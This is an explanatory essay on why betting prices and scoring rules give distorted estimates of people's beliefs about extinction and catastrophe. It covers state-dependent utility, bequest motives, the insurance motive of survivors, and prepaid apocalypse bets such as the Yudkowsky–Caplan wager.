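Tsakas states the general result. Suppose we replace a person's actual beliefs with any others that give every state a positive probability, and multiply the utility of money in each state by the person's actual probability for that state divided by the new one. The product of probability and utility stays the same in every state, so the person makes all the same choices. For example, we can turn the second person in the table into the third by multiplying the utility of money by 0.2/0.5 if the event happens and by 0.8/0.5 if it does not, which reduces k from 0.5 to 0.125. Even with a complete record of someone's choices among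 acts, we could not tell which description is true.

Economists usually choose the description in which k is 1 and call its probability the person's belief. Tsakas considers this choice arbitrary. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that it can even give one person two different probabilities for the same event, depending on which prizes the observer counts as constant. Their example uses two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state.

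Suppose someone who spends only euros thinks there is an even chance that the dollar will lose half its value. They will pay 50 euro cents for a contract that pays one euro if this happens, but only 33 US cents for a contract that pays one dollar. Someone who spends only dollars and thinks the chance is one in three will quote the same two prices. An observer who assumes that the dollar keeps its value will infer a probability of 33 per cent for both people, while one who assumes that the euro does will infer 50 per cent for both. To infer each person's belief correctly, the observer has to know which currency that person spends.

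### Stakes outside the bet

An expert's other possessions can have a similar effect. In a 1988 paper, Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler set out the conditions under which lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes recover an expert's true probability. All three work if the expert's utility is linear in money. If it is not, lotteries still work provided the expert has no other stake in the event (the "no-stakes condition"), while scoring rules and promissory notes also require very small payments.

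The no-stakes condition resembles Ramsey's neutrality, but it concerns the expert's fortune. The bonuses in Burkina Faso violated this condition by making people richer in one outcome than in the other. Death can change the value of an extra dollar without changing the person's wealth. So someone whose utility rises linearly with money, but much more slowly after their death than while they live, will still quote a distorted price.

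Kadane and colleagues report particularly extreme results for a market at equilibrium. Trading itself can produce such results. A person who can buy and sell contracts freely keeps trading until their break-even price equals the market price, because until then another trade would benefit them. Suppose two people each have a wealth of 100 and a utility equal to the logarithm of their wealth, and the market price of a contract is 10 per cent. One has a credence of 20 per cent and buys until they would have 200 if the event happened and 89 if it did not. The other has a credence of 5 per cent and sells until they would have 50 if the event happened and 106 if it did not. Each would now value one more small contract at 10 per cent. An interviewer who asked for their break-even prices would learn the market price but nothing about how far they disagreed.

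An observer who knew the contents of both portfolios could correct for the distortion. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* reaches a comparable conclusion about experts who care which decision their forecast leads to. A sponsor who knows exactly what the expert stands to gain can design a payment that makes honest reporting the expert's best choice. If the sponsor knows this only roughly, the payment can only limit how far the report departs from an honest one. The limits may be wide for a lethal event. If an observer knows only that k lies between 0.05 and 0.5, a price of 11.1 per cent is compatible with any credence from 20 to 71 per cent.

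### Watching people change the odds

Drèze proposed to learn more by observing people who can influence the event. Economists call this moral hazard, after the insured person who takes less care. In *Espérance morale avec risque moral* (1987), he justifies the approach by weakening an axiom introduced by Aumann and Frank Anscombe. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two bets a person holds. Under the original axiom, they don't care whether the toss comes before or after the outcome of the bets is known. That is plausible for bets on the weather, but if the bets are on whether their own bicycle will be stolen, they would prefer the toss to come first so that they can decide whether to use a second lock. A preference for an early toss is therefore a sign that people believe they can affect the outcome.

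A simplified calculation shows how such influence can separate belief from the worth of money. Suppose a driver pays for contracts with money they would otherwise spend straight away. Their price for a death contract is proportional to pk and their price for a survival contract to 1 − p. Now they take a precaution that they believe lowers their risk from 20 to 10 per cent, and that does not alter what money is worth to them. The price they will pay for the death contract halves, and the price for the survival contract rises by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. These two factors do not depend on k. If r is the factor for the death contract and s the factor for the survival contract, then

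p = (s − 1) / (s − r)

which here is 0.125 / 0.625, or 20 per cent. The observer has recovered the driver's original credence without knowing how they value money after death.

The calculation fails if k is zero, because the death contract is then worthless both before and after the precaution, so r is undefined. The survival contract alone does not determine p, because a factor of 1.125 would also fit a fall in risk from 60 to 55 per cent. The survival contract would be enough if the precaution removed the risk completely, since s would then equal 1 / (1 − p). A driver can come close to removing the risk by staying off the roads for a year.

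Nobody has a comparable precaution against extinction, and few people can affect its probability at all. If a donation lowered the risk from 20 per cent to 19.9999 per cent, the donor's prices would change by at most five parts in a million, far too little to measure. Drèze's approach might conceivably work for a head of government or the director of a dangerous laboratory, but not for an ordinary forecaster.

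Some choices reveal a belief about death without involving money. A patient might have to choose between an operation with a known death rate of 15 per cent and a drug whose risk they must judge for themselves. If the two are otherwise alike and the patient prefers the operation, they must think the drug's death rate is higher than 15 per cent. If the event in the table were death from the drug, the three people would choose differently here, although they agree about every bet. No one can offer such a choice for extinction, because it would require a second world with a known risk.

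In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues against what he describes as the prevailing view, that the problem can be solved only if the decision-maker can influence the event. He also argues that some models of belief are less exposed to the problem than others.

### Asking about imaginary risks

In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind published another approach, which adds to a person's ordinary preferences the ones they would have if they were given the probabilities of the states. For an extinction contract, an interviewer could ask, "If you knew that the risk was exactly 50 per cent, what would you pay?" A 50 per cent risk means odds of 1, so the odds implied by the answer equal k. Dividing the odds implied by the person's actual price by k then gives their credence, expressed as odds.

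The second person in the table would answer 33 per cent to the hypothetical question. This implies odds of one to two, so k is 0.5. Their actual price implies odds of one to eight. Dividing one-eighth by one-half gives odds of one to four, or a credence of 20 per cent. The third person's hypothetical and actual prices are both 11.1 per cent, so they must already believe that the risk is 50 per cent.

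For extinction, this method requires people to know how they would value money in a world they have never seen, and to answer truthfully when nobody can enforce their answers. It also requires k to be above zero, since otherwise both prices are zero. An interviewer could avoid money by asking whether the person would exchange their real situation for one with a known 15 per cent risk of extinction. Someone who puts the real risk at 20 per cent and wants humanity to survive should say yes. But nobody can carry out the exchange, so the answer is no more trustworthy than a plain statement of the probability.

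This is a considerable concession for economists, who turned to bets because they wanted evidence from behaviour rather than talk. Baccelli accepts it. He thinks any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices, and he takes this to be the main lesson of the problem.

Tsakas objects that hypothetical data of this kind are cumbersome to collect. He also reviews two 1999 payment schemes, one by Karni and one by Karni and Jean-Yves Jaffray, which assume that money can add only a limited amount of utility in each state. The forecasts approach the forecaster's true beliefs as the payments grow without bound, so the experimenter must either pay enormous sums or use imaginary payments. Even unlimited payments would achieve nothing if the forecaster has no use for money after extinction.

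### Betting on something else

Tsakas's own solution keeps real bets but changes what people bet on. He starts from a variation on Aumann's example, in which Guillain-Barré syndrome has paralysed a husband and his wife would value extra money more if he recovered. The husband joins a drug trial in which he is equally likely to get the drug or a placebo, and his wife doesn't know which he got. She cares very much whether he recovers but, given that outcome, doesn't care whether he had the drug. Tsakas calls the treatment a proxy.

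An experimenter can therefore offer her two bets on whether he had the drug or the placebo, one that counts only if her husband recovers and another that counts only if he does not. Within each bet, money is worth the same to her whether she wins or loses, so her prices reflect her beliefs. Suppose she believes that he has a 20 per cent chance of recovery with the placebo and 40 per cent with the drug. If he recovers, the odds are two to one that he had the drug. If he remains paralysed, they are 0.6 to 0.8, or 0.75 to one. The algebra is the same as for the driver's precaution. Her credence that he will recover on the placebo is (1 − 0.75) / (2 − 0.75), which is 20 per cent.

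Tsakas acknowledges that the method still depends on an assumption about what the wife cares about. He compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. It is much easier to believe that she is indifferent to the treatment, given her husband's state of health, than that she is indifferent to his health.

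For extinction, the proxy might be a secret draw that decides whether a dangerous laboratory receives extra inspections. One bet on the draw would count only if humanity survived, and forecasters would have good reason to price it honestly. The other would count only if humanity died out, so it would be as worthless as an extinction contract to a person with a k of zero. In Tsakas's example, money has some worth in both outcomes, so his method could suit catastrophes that leave survivors and working courts, provided people believed the draw would noticeably change the risk.

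### Whether "bias" is the right word

Calling bets on extinction "biased" can mean two things. Psychologists use the word for a systematic error in someone's judgement, while statisticians use it for an estimation method that consistently misses its target in one direction, even if nobody has made an error of judgement. Inferring a credence from the price of an extinction contract is biased in the statistical sense whenever k differs from 1.

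The right response to a low price depends on its cause. Better evidence or training could help if forecasters believe too readily in survival, but training won't help if the measurement is at fault. Tsakas describes the same uncertainty in research on motivated beliefs, where psychologists and economists report that people overestimate their own skill and the chances of political events they would like. People who want an outcome may value money differently if it occurs, so researchers who pay for accuracy can confuse wishful thinking with an ordinary response to the payment. A low price for an extinction contract could likewise come from wishful thinking, a low k or both.

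Some theorists would reject the idea that a person can hold a sound credence but bet at a distorted price. Tsakas notes that much of the axiomatic literature treats a belief as a parameter in a model of choice, without much concern for whether it is what the person actually thinks. If choices among bets were the only evidence, the three rows of the table would describe the person equally well. The patient's choice between the operation and the drug counts against that view, because people who make identical bets could differ on which treatment to choose.

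The word "bias" also fits some forecasts worse than others. A person who declines an extinction contract has asserted nothing about the risk. But suppose the same person has a credence of 20 per cent and enters 2.4 per cent on a form that asks for their probability, because a scoring rule rewards them for it. They have answered a direct question falsely, and "misreport" describes this more accurately than "bias".

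## Whether money is worth nothing in worlds where the bettor dies

The original argument assumes that k is zero, but most people place some value on money even in worlds where they die. In a catastrophe, k depends on who else dies, how quickly they die and how well the survivors live.

### Heirs and life insurance

A life insurance policy is a death contract. The buyer pays a premium now, and the insurer pays a large sum if the buyer dies within the term. Many parents buy these policies, which someone with a k of zero would never do, because the payout would be worth nothing to them.

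The price formula gives a lower limit for such a buyer's k. Suppose a woman knows that she has a 0.2 per cent chance of dying this year, and she pays 0.3 per cent of the sum insured because the insurer has to cover its costs. The odds implied by the price are about 1.5 times the odds of her death, so her k was at least 1.5 before she bought the policy. A buyer who overestimated her risk could have a lower k.

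Viscusi and Evans (1990), in *Utility Functions That Depend on Health Status*, explain why economists stopped treating death as a financial loss. A risk-averse person values extra money more when they are poor. If death were equivalent to a large fall in income, dying would make money more valuable to the person who died, which is absurd. Robert Eisner and Robert Strotz noticed this problem in 1961 while analysing flight insurance, and suggested a separate "bequest function" for the utility of money after death.

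Viscusi and Evans consider it uncontroversial that death lowers the marginal utility of money when income is held fixed. This is consistent with Breyer and Felder's underinsured parent, whose k is above 1, because the family's income falls when the parent's wages stop.

An annuity is the opposite kind of contract. It pays an income for life and nothing afterwards, so it amounts to a series of survival contracts. The economist Menahem Yaari showed in 1965 that someone who doesn't care about leaving money behind should put all their savings into annuities if the price is fair. Few retired people do this, but we can infer little about the size of k from their choice. They may want to leave money to their children, but they may also be saving for medical bills or put off by the insurer's charges.

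### When the heirs die too

Life insurance works because people usually die at different times. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) analyses what changes when everyone dies together. In its model, each person has a constant chance m of dying in any year, and humanity has a constant chance M of dying out. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of future consumption by (1 − m)(1 − M) for every year of delay, so both risks affect them in the same way. If the population is constant and a person values their descendants' consumption as much as their own, they multiply only by 1 − M, because births replace the people who die.

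With m at 2 per cent and M at 0.5 per cent, consumption 30 years from now keeps 47 per cent of its value for the selfish person and 86 per cent for the altruistic one. If M doubles to 1 per cent, these figures fall to 40 and 74 per cent. Both fall by about a seventh, because extinction would kill the altruist's descendants too. The altruist could therefore have a k close to 1 for their own death but zero for extinction.

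Leaving the winnings to a good cause fails for a similar reason. A hospital could not use the money without patients and staff. Some people care about things that could outlast humanity, such as forests or wild animals, but money could not help those either, because it works by getting other people to do things, and nobody would be left to pay. A k of zero is therefore much easier to defend for extinction than for a car accident, since it no longer depends on the bettor being selfish.

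In a smaller catastrophe, a bequest is useful only if the bettor dies and an heir survives. If each has an independent chance s of surviving, the probability of this outcome is s(1 − s). It peaks at 25 per cent, when s is one half, and falls towards zero as the catastrophe becomes either harmless or completely lethal. Families who live together face similar dangers, so the outcome is even less likely for them.

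### Time to spend the winnings

Some lethal events come with a warning. If astronomers found an asteroid that was certain to destroy the Earth in six months, a contract that paid on the discovery would leave the winner time to spend the money.

For someone living on savings, the money would still be worth very little. Take a person with savings of W, no other income and logarithmic utility, who expects to live for T years and spreads their spending evenly. An extra unit of money is worth T / W to them. If they learn that they have only t years left, they can spend W / t a year, and an extra unit is worth t / W. Dividing the second value by the first gives

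k = t / T

If the person has six months left instead of 30 years, k is one sixtieth, and a credence of 5 per cent gives a price of only 0.09 per cent. The person already has more money than they can enjoy in that time.

By contrast, a person who lives on wages and has no savings or credit spends the same amount each month whether they have six months left or 30 years, as long as the wages continue. A small extra sum is about as useful to them in either case, so their k is close to 1. Having time to spend the winnings therefore matters most to people with little money of their own.

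Both calculations assume that money keeps its purchasing power. One dying patient can book a long holiday, but if everyone had six months to live, many pilots and hotel workers would presumably stop working. People would also try to spend their savings, so prices would rise and the winnings would buy less. If a contract pays only once people have died, the winner may have no time to spend the money.

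### Being right and giving warning

People also bet for reasons other than money. Some want the satisfaction of being right, which extinction would take away along with the winnings. Others want to warn people or show that they mean what they say, and they get this benefit as soon as they bet.

Let v be the value of this immediate benefit for each contract, measured in money at its worth if the event does not happen. The bettor is then indifferent when

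pk(1 − q) + v = (1 − p)q

which gives

q = (pk + v) / (pk + 1 − p)

If k is zero, the price is v / (1 − p). Someone who values the warning at 0.02 per contract would pay 2.5 per cent if their credence were 20 per cent, and 2.0 per cent if it were 1 per cent. The wish to warn others can keep the price above zero, but the price then mostly reflects how much the bettor values the warning. A very committed campaigner might pay more than their credence.

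Valuing honesty helps more when someone has to state a probability than when they trade, because a trader can decline a contract without saying anything false. In the earlier example of the quadratic scoring rule, reporting 2.4 per cent instead of an honest 20 per cent gained only about 0.025 of the maximum payment, or 25 cents if the maximum is $10. Even a mild dislike of giving a false answer could outweigh that. Smaller payments would further weaken the temptation to misreport, but they would not have the same effect on a trader.

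### Why survivors may overpay

People who survive a catastrophe still need money. Let s be the bettor's chance of surviving if the event happens. Let R be the marginal utility of money for a survivor divided by its marginal utility without the event. Finally, let b be the worth of a unit of money left behind if the bettor dies, measured on the same scale. Then

k = s · R + (1 − s) · b

Suppose a bettor has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a catastrophe that reduces survivors' consumption by 30 per cent. Under logarithmic utility, marginal utility is one divided by consumption, so R is 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43. If the bettor places no value on bequests, k is 0.9 × 1.43, or about 1.29. A credence of 5 per cent then gives a break-even price of about 6.3 per cent.

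The distortion is now pessimistic because the contract acts as insurance. It pays when the buyer will probably be alive and poor, so the buyer is willing to pay more than the average payout. An observer who reads the price as a probability will therefore overestimate the risk.

With logarithmic utility and no bequests, the direction of the distortion depends on whether the proportional fall in a survivor's consumption is greater than the bettor's chance of dying. If consumption falls by a fraction d, k equals s / (1 − d), which exceeds 1 whenever d is greater than the chance of dying, 1 − s. The table shows several combinations for a credence of 5 per cent.

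| Chance of surviving the event (s) | Fall in survivors' consumption (d) | Relative worth of money (k) | Price at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 1.10 | 5.5% |
| 90% | 30% | 1.29 | 6.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 50% | 30% | 0.71 | 3.6% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.25 | 1.3% |
| 0% | – | 0 | 0% |

Greater risk aversion strengthens the insurance motive. If marginal utility falls with the square of consumption, R in the worked example rises to 2.04 and the price rises to 8.8 per cent.

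In an ordinary insurance market, a seller who doesn't share the buyer's danger can offer a price close to the true probability. But a global catastrophe would impoverish the sellers too. If every trader had a credence of 5 per cent and a k of 1.29, none would sell for less than 6.3 per cent, so the market price would overstate the risk even though they all agreed about it.

The price could come back down if the seller might not pay, because the buyer would then multiply the original price by the chance of payment. A one-in-four chance of default would reduce 6.3 per cent to about 4.8 per cent, slightly below the credence. The price could also fall if survivors end up richer. Real wages in England rose after the Black Death because workers had become scarce. If survivors' consumption rose by 30 per cent instead of falling, k would be 0.69 and the price 3.5 per cent.

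The direction of the distortion can therefore differ between hazards. Suppose a bettor's credences for the near future match the Metaculus forecasts of a catastrophe given earlier, 2.86 per cent for nuclear war and 6.16 per cent for AI. For simplicity, let k be zero if the catastrophe causes near extinction and 1.29 if it is less severe. Near extinction accounts for 2 per cent of the nuclear risk and 55 per cent of the AI risk, so the average k is 1.26 for nuclear war and 0.58 for AI. The bettor would pay 3.6 per cent for the nuclear contract and 3.7 per cent for the AI contract. An observer would conclude that the bettor considers the two catastrophes about equally likely, although the bettor's credence in the AI catastrophe is more than twice as high.

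Growiec and Prettner note that the term "existential catastrophe" covers an AI takeover in which humans survive but permanently lose power, as well as human extinction. In such a takeover, the bettor's s could be close to 1, and k would depend mainly on whether people could still own property and buy what they wanted.

### What illness does to the worth of money

Researchers cannot survey the dead, so the closest measurements concern people who are ill or injured. Viscusi and Evans used a 1982 survey in which interviewers showed chemical workers a warning label for one of four substances, chosen at random, and told them that the substance would replace the chemical they worked with. The analysis covers 249 workers who thought the change would make their job more dangerous. On average, they raised their estimate of the yearly risk of injury from 8 to 25 per cent and asked for 17 per cent more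 pay to accept the higher risk.

Each answer gives two jobs that the worker considers equally good, one with the old risk and wage and one with the new risk and a higher wage. Viscusi and Evans also calculated the compensation each worker would receive after an injury, usually a little under two thirds of earnings. Because risks, wages and compensation varied between workers, Viscusi and Evans could estimate the loss of wellbeing from an injury separately from how much an extra dollar is worth afterwards.

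Viscusi and Evans's main estimate is that an extra dollar is worth 0.77 times as much after an injury as in good health. A second model, which assumes logarithmic utility, gives 0.93. The main method gives 0.82 for workers who saw a label for TNT and 0.42 for workers who saw one for asbestos. It gives 2.5 for a chemical that only irritates the eyes temporarily, though with a wide margin of error. Viscusi and Evans find this plausible because sore eyes don't stop people from enjoying what they buy. Evans and Viscusi (1991), in *Estimation of State-Dependent Utility Functions Using Survey Data*, similarly found that consumers treated all but one of the minor, temporary health effects they studied like a drop in income.

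Some studies suggest that chronic disease lowers the value of money to people who have it. In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?*, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo (2013) used data on the same Americans over time to examine how the effect of illness on wellbeing varied with long-term income. They measured wellbeing by whether people said they had been happy for most of the past week. If illness reduces happiness more among richer people than among poorer people, income must add less to the happiness of the sick. They estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases reduces the marginal utility of consumption by 10 to 25 per cent, relative to its level in people with no chronic disease.

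In *Fit to consume*, Leive and Sun (2025) tracked the actual spending of 12,742 people in Singapore, mostly in their fifties and sixties, through monthly surveys from 2015 to 2019. When people's health declined by one standard deviation, their everyday spending, including meals out and holidays, fell by 10 per cent. People who can move money between months should spend less when extra spending is worth less to them, and Leive and Sun calculate that marginal utility is 3.5 per cent higher for each standard deviation of better health. Medical bills could also have forced people to cut back, but this is less likely because people with more money in their compulsory medical savings accounts cut their spending by similar amounts.

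Other researchers find the opposite. *Health and the Marginal Utility of Consumption* estimates how much extra income Europeans need after a decline in health to feel as well off financially as before. It concludes that difficulty with everyday activities such as washing or dressing raises marginal utility by about 28 per cent. A disabled person may have to pay for help that a healthy person doesn't need.

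Differences between people may explain part of the disagreement. In *Heterogeneity in State-Dependent Utility*, Brown, Goda and McGarry (2016) used survey questions to measure how individuals value money in good and bad health. The answers varied widely, and standard personal characteristics explained little of the variation. In *Income Gradients in Health-State Dependence*, De Donder, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) found that poor health lowers the marginal utility of consumption for older Europeans with low incomes but raises it for those with the very highest incomes. They consider the possibility that richer people can buy services at home that make up for a disability, while poorer people cannot afford to adapt.

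If everyone who survived the catastrophe in the worked example had an injury that multiplied the worth of money by 0.77, k would fall from 1.29 to 0.99 and the price would almost equal the 5 per cent credence. If their disabilities instead raised the worth of money by 28 per cent, the price would be 8.0 per cent. The evidence about illness therefore cannot show whether bets on a survivable catastrophe are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

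Studies of how illness changes the value of money are even weaker evidence about its value after death. A severely disabled person may value money highly because it buys care, yet have no use for it the next day if they die. No trend from mild to severe illness could predict that change. The studies also measure what money is worth to a living person, whereas its worth after death depends on how much that person wants to provide for others. De Donder and colleagues point out that insurance choices, which might show how strong that wish is, are hard to interpret without assumptions about bequest motives.

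### Whether indifference is rational

The argument also raises the question of whether a rational person can be indifferent to what happens after their death. David Hume thought that reason alone rules out very few preferences. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. The argument about bets uses a similar idea of rationality, which requires consistency but not concern for anyone else.

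The Greek philosopher Epicurus gave the best-known reason for not fearing death, which is that we never exist at the same time as our death. Yet his will provided for his school and for the children of his friend Metrodorus, and Cicero later accused him of inconsistency. A possible defence is that a person can believe nothing after death will be bad for them and still want, while alive, their friend's children to be looked after. That wish is enough to make k positive, even though the person will never know whether it came true.

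Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that people can have interests that survive them. On his account, someone who breaks a promise to a dying man, or ruins his reputation after his death, harms the man who was once alive. If Feinberg is right, leaving money to protect such an interest can benefit the person who leaves it. But his argument doesn't show that everyone has such an interest, or that money would serve it.

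Indifference has more serious consequences when people can affect the event. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere. A physicist who cared only about their own remaining years would have counted that outcome as a loss of perhaps 30 years, no worse than dying in the war. Such a physicist would have accepted a small chance of ending all life in exchange for a slightly larger reduction in their own chance of being killed. That choice would be consistent, but most people would reject it because they care about their children and other people.

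Samuel Scheffler tests how far such concern extends in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He expects that most people would be deeply distressed, and that many would see less point in projects such as looking for a cure for cancer. If he is right, few people are indifferent to human extinction. But people who care about extinction still have no use for money after it happens, so even someone who cares most about humanity's survival can have a k of zero.

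## Loans, interest rates and money locked up until the date

People who expect extinction have no use for money afterwards, but they may have plenty of use for it beforehand. In the standard bet on extinction, the optimist therefore pays the pessimist now, and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if the world survives.

The terms of such a prepaid bet imply a credence. Suppose the pessimist receives X today and owes Y in T years. Let r be the real interest rate, meaning the yearly rate after inflation, and suppose X today is worth as much to the pessimist as X(1 + r)ᵀ on the later date if they are sure to be alive then. With a credence p in extinction, they break even when

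X · (1 + r)ᵀ = (1 − p) · Y

The relative worth of money, k, does not appear, because nobody pays anything after extinction. On paper, the bet removes the distortion completely.

### Hanson's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, proposed an early version in "The Apocalypse Bet" (2007). In his example, one person thinks gold will become worthless in 2020, and another thinks this won't happen before 2030. The optimist pays the pessimist one ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, and the pessimist pays back two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030. Yudkowsky imagined a market in such deals and hoped it would give a date for the apocalypse. The market would not distinguish between kinds of apocalypse, or between an apocalypse and a friendly superintelligence that made gold worthless.

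Robin Hanson replied that these bets would only reveal interest rates. In the gold example, the borrower repays each ounce with two ounces ten years later, so the bet is a loan at 7.2 per cent a year. The rate on a loan depends partly on whether people expect to have to repay it and partly on how much they prefer having things sooner, and Hanson saw no easy way to separate the two.

The objection is stronger if the pessimist can get ordinary credit, say at 4 per cent. They should borrow until another dollar today is no longer worth the repayment. After that, they will accept a prepaid bet only if its implied interest rate is below 4 per cent, whether their credence in extinction is 10 per cent or 60 per cent. The more worried person borrows more but has the same break-even terms. Traders in an ordinary market likewise keep buying until their break-even price matches the market's.

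Yudkowsky asked whether a market limited to people who had thought about superintelligence might produce a different rate. Hanson said he would like to see markets in very long-term interest rates, but that nobody could control what the traders were thinking about. Yudkowsky later conceded and added a note to his post saying the idea would not work.

The economist Garett Jones proposed a similar contract on Econlib (2012) and called it an "uninsurance policy". The pessimist collects $1 now and, if the world still exists in 12 years, repays it with the normal return plus a little extra. Jones suggested repaying $2 if the pessimist can offer collateral and perhaps $4 otherwise, equivalent to yearly interest rates of 5.9 and 12.2 per cent. *Betting on bad futures*, a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, points out that Jones never answered Hanson's objection.

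### A hundred dollars until 2030

In January 2017, Yudkowsky made a prepaid bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned" AI (roughly, AI that nobody controls and that does not share human aims) ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are alive on the Earth's surface on that date. He also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, though he probably couldn't collect.

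Doubling money in 13 years takes a real return of about 5.5 per cent a year. Caplan could double his money without Yudkowsky if real interest rates reached that level, so he called the deal primarily a bet that they would stay below it. At lower rates, the terms are fair to Yudkowsky only if he assigns a substantial probability to doom.

| Real interest rate | What $100 grows to by 2030 | Credence at which the terms are fair |
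|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 1% | $114 | 43% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 3% | $147 | 27% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $200 | 0% |

At a real rate of 2 per cent, an observer might conclude that Yudkowsky's credence was at least 35 per cent, but he wrote in a comment under the announcement that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He joked that he wanted to exploit Caplan's betting record by having him bet on the world's survival. Caplan had won all of his bets, while Yudkowsky had lost two worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one against the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency.

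We can infer even less from Caplan's side of the bet about the probability he assigned to extinction. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, extinction would make his savings as worthless as Yudkowsky's promise. He only has to compare the outcomes in which he lives, where $200 is better than $129 however likely he thinks extinction is. Caplan recognized part of this when he said he would have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, because he could never collect if it happened.

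A commenter on the same page described an older, different bet. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to break even if he puts the chance of that outcome at 1 per cent. Someone could take Yudkowsky's side because they think such an AI would almost certainly destroy the world, or because they think nobody will ever build one.

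A much larger bet followed in 2024. Vasco Grilo, who puts the yearly risk of human extinction over the next decade at about one in ten million, sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In return, Greg Colbourn, who supports the group, promised to pay Grilo €20,000, adjusted for American inflation, if Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027.

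Doubling the money in three years and eight months amounts to a real rate of about 21 per cent. If money otherwise earns 2 per cent, the borrower breaks even if the chance of extinction within the period is 46 per cent. Colbourn said his median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, which puts his credence for the period just under 50 per cent, so the terms roughly matched his stated belief. He also had other reasons to bet. He thought €10,000 would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much in 2028, and he wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said. One critic thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a statement of probability when much of the benefit is publicity.

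### Spending the money and paying it back

Several people told Colbourn that he should have taken out a loan instead. He replied that banks had refused him a mortgage because he had no stable income, although he owned property and other investments. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10 per cent, but the lender could demand more collateral if prices fell. Hanson's objection applies to people who can borrow as much as they like at the market rate. If someone cannot, as seems true of Colbourn, the repayment they accept in a prepaid bet may still be evidence of their credence. However, an opponent also has most reason to worry that people whom banks turn down will not repay.

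Even an honest borrower gains from the bet only if he spends the money before the apocalypse. Suppose Yudkowsky had guaranteed his debt by setting aside enough money to grow to $200 by 2030. At 2 per cent interest, he would have needed $155. He would have received $100 and locked up $155, leaving him with $55 less to spend before the apocalypse than if he had never bet. Yudkowsky raised the same problem with Colbourn's deal.

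Collateral that people can keep using avoids this cost. The essayist Gwern, who described a similar instrument in *Life contract*, commented on Jones's post that someone who mortgages a house can still live in it while using the money. But a bank will make that loan without any view on existential risk, so the borrower needs the bet only if the opponent offers a better rate than the bank. Colbourn looked into using his house to guarantee larger bets, but heard that a court would probably not enforce the contract.

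The pessimist could also spend everything and repay the debt from later earnings. One suggestion is to settle the bet on the agreed date but give the loser a year to find the money. This works for someone who has a good salary and expects to keep it, but bankruptcy law may cancel the debt, and even if AI doesn't wipe out humanity, it might still take the pessimist's job.

Default is a particular problem because the belief that makes someone want the bet also gives them a reason to spend the money needed to repay it. Jones thought the barrier to getting rich from such policies was the pessimist's "own trustworthiness" rather than the apocalypse. His two prices are a guaranteed $2 and an unsecured promise of $4, and a lender is indifferent between them if they expect half of the borrowers who make unsecured promises to default. A borrower who intends to pay, and whose money would otherwise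 earn 2 per cent, should accept the $2 terms only if their credence in doom is at least 37 per cent, and the $4 terms only if it is at least 68 per cent. A borrower who intends to default should accept either at any credence, so a lender who cannot tell the two kinds of borrower apart learns little from a borrower's acceptance.

Borrowers may also die of something else. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2007 post imagined an old hedonist who cares nothing for his heirs and bets on the apocalypse to get spending money, knowing that he will probably be dead when the debt falls due. The effect can be large even for younger people. If a borrower has a 20 per cent chance of dying from ordinary causes before 2030, and the debt dies with them, the terms of the Caplan bet are fair at a credence of 19 per cent instead of 35. The contract passes the debt to Yudkowsky's main heir, provided that heir has inherited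 more than $200 from him. Colbourn's promise also includes his heirs. Such clauses help only if the borrower cares about the heirs' money and the heirs know about the bet and honour it.

Even a sincere pessimist has little reason to borrow if they have savings, though critics sometimes take the absence of such debts as evidence that people who predict doom don't believe it. One commenter on Jones's post found it odd that survivalists were not deeply in debt. But suppose someone has $600,000 to live on for two decades, earns no interest, and has logarithmic utility. If they are sure to survive, they should spend $300,000 in each decade. If they expect an even chance of extinction between the decades, they should spend $400,000 in the first, which is a third more, and keep $200,000 for the second, without borrowing anything.

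### Betting on what might prevent extinction

In a short LessWrong post in 2026, Simon Lermen said he thought that prepaid bets gave the pessimist only a brief and mostly useless period in which to spend the money. He suggested betting instead on events that would make survival more likely, such as a moratorium on new data centres in the United States. A pessimist who wins would then have more years to enjoy the winnings. If the moratorium fails, the pessimist loses money in a world where they expect to die sooner anyway.

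Suppose a pessimist thinks that a moratorium has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the following decade if it passes and a 40 per cent chance if it fails. Suppose also that winnings are useful only to someone who survives that decade. Money is then worth twice as much to the pessimist with a moratorium as without one. Under the price formula, this doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, so the pessimist will pay up to 18 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes.

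The pessimist gains from this trade, but observers learn little about the probability of doom. Survival chances of 20 and 10 per cent would produce the same ratio and the same price. The market's estimate for the moratorium may also become less accurate, because traders pay for how useful the winnings would be as well as how likely they are. Readers also objected that a very good policy might make everyone so safe and prosperous that money hardly mattered. They added that a pessimist who bets on the moratorium can no longer spend that money campaigning for it, and that the bet could even reward an opponent for blocking it.

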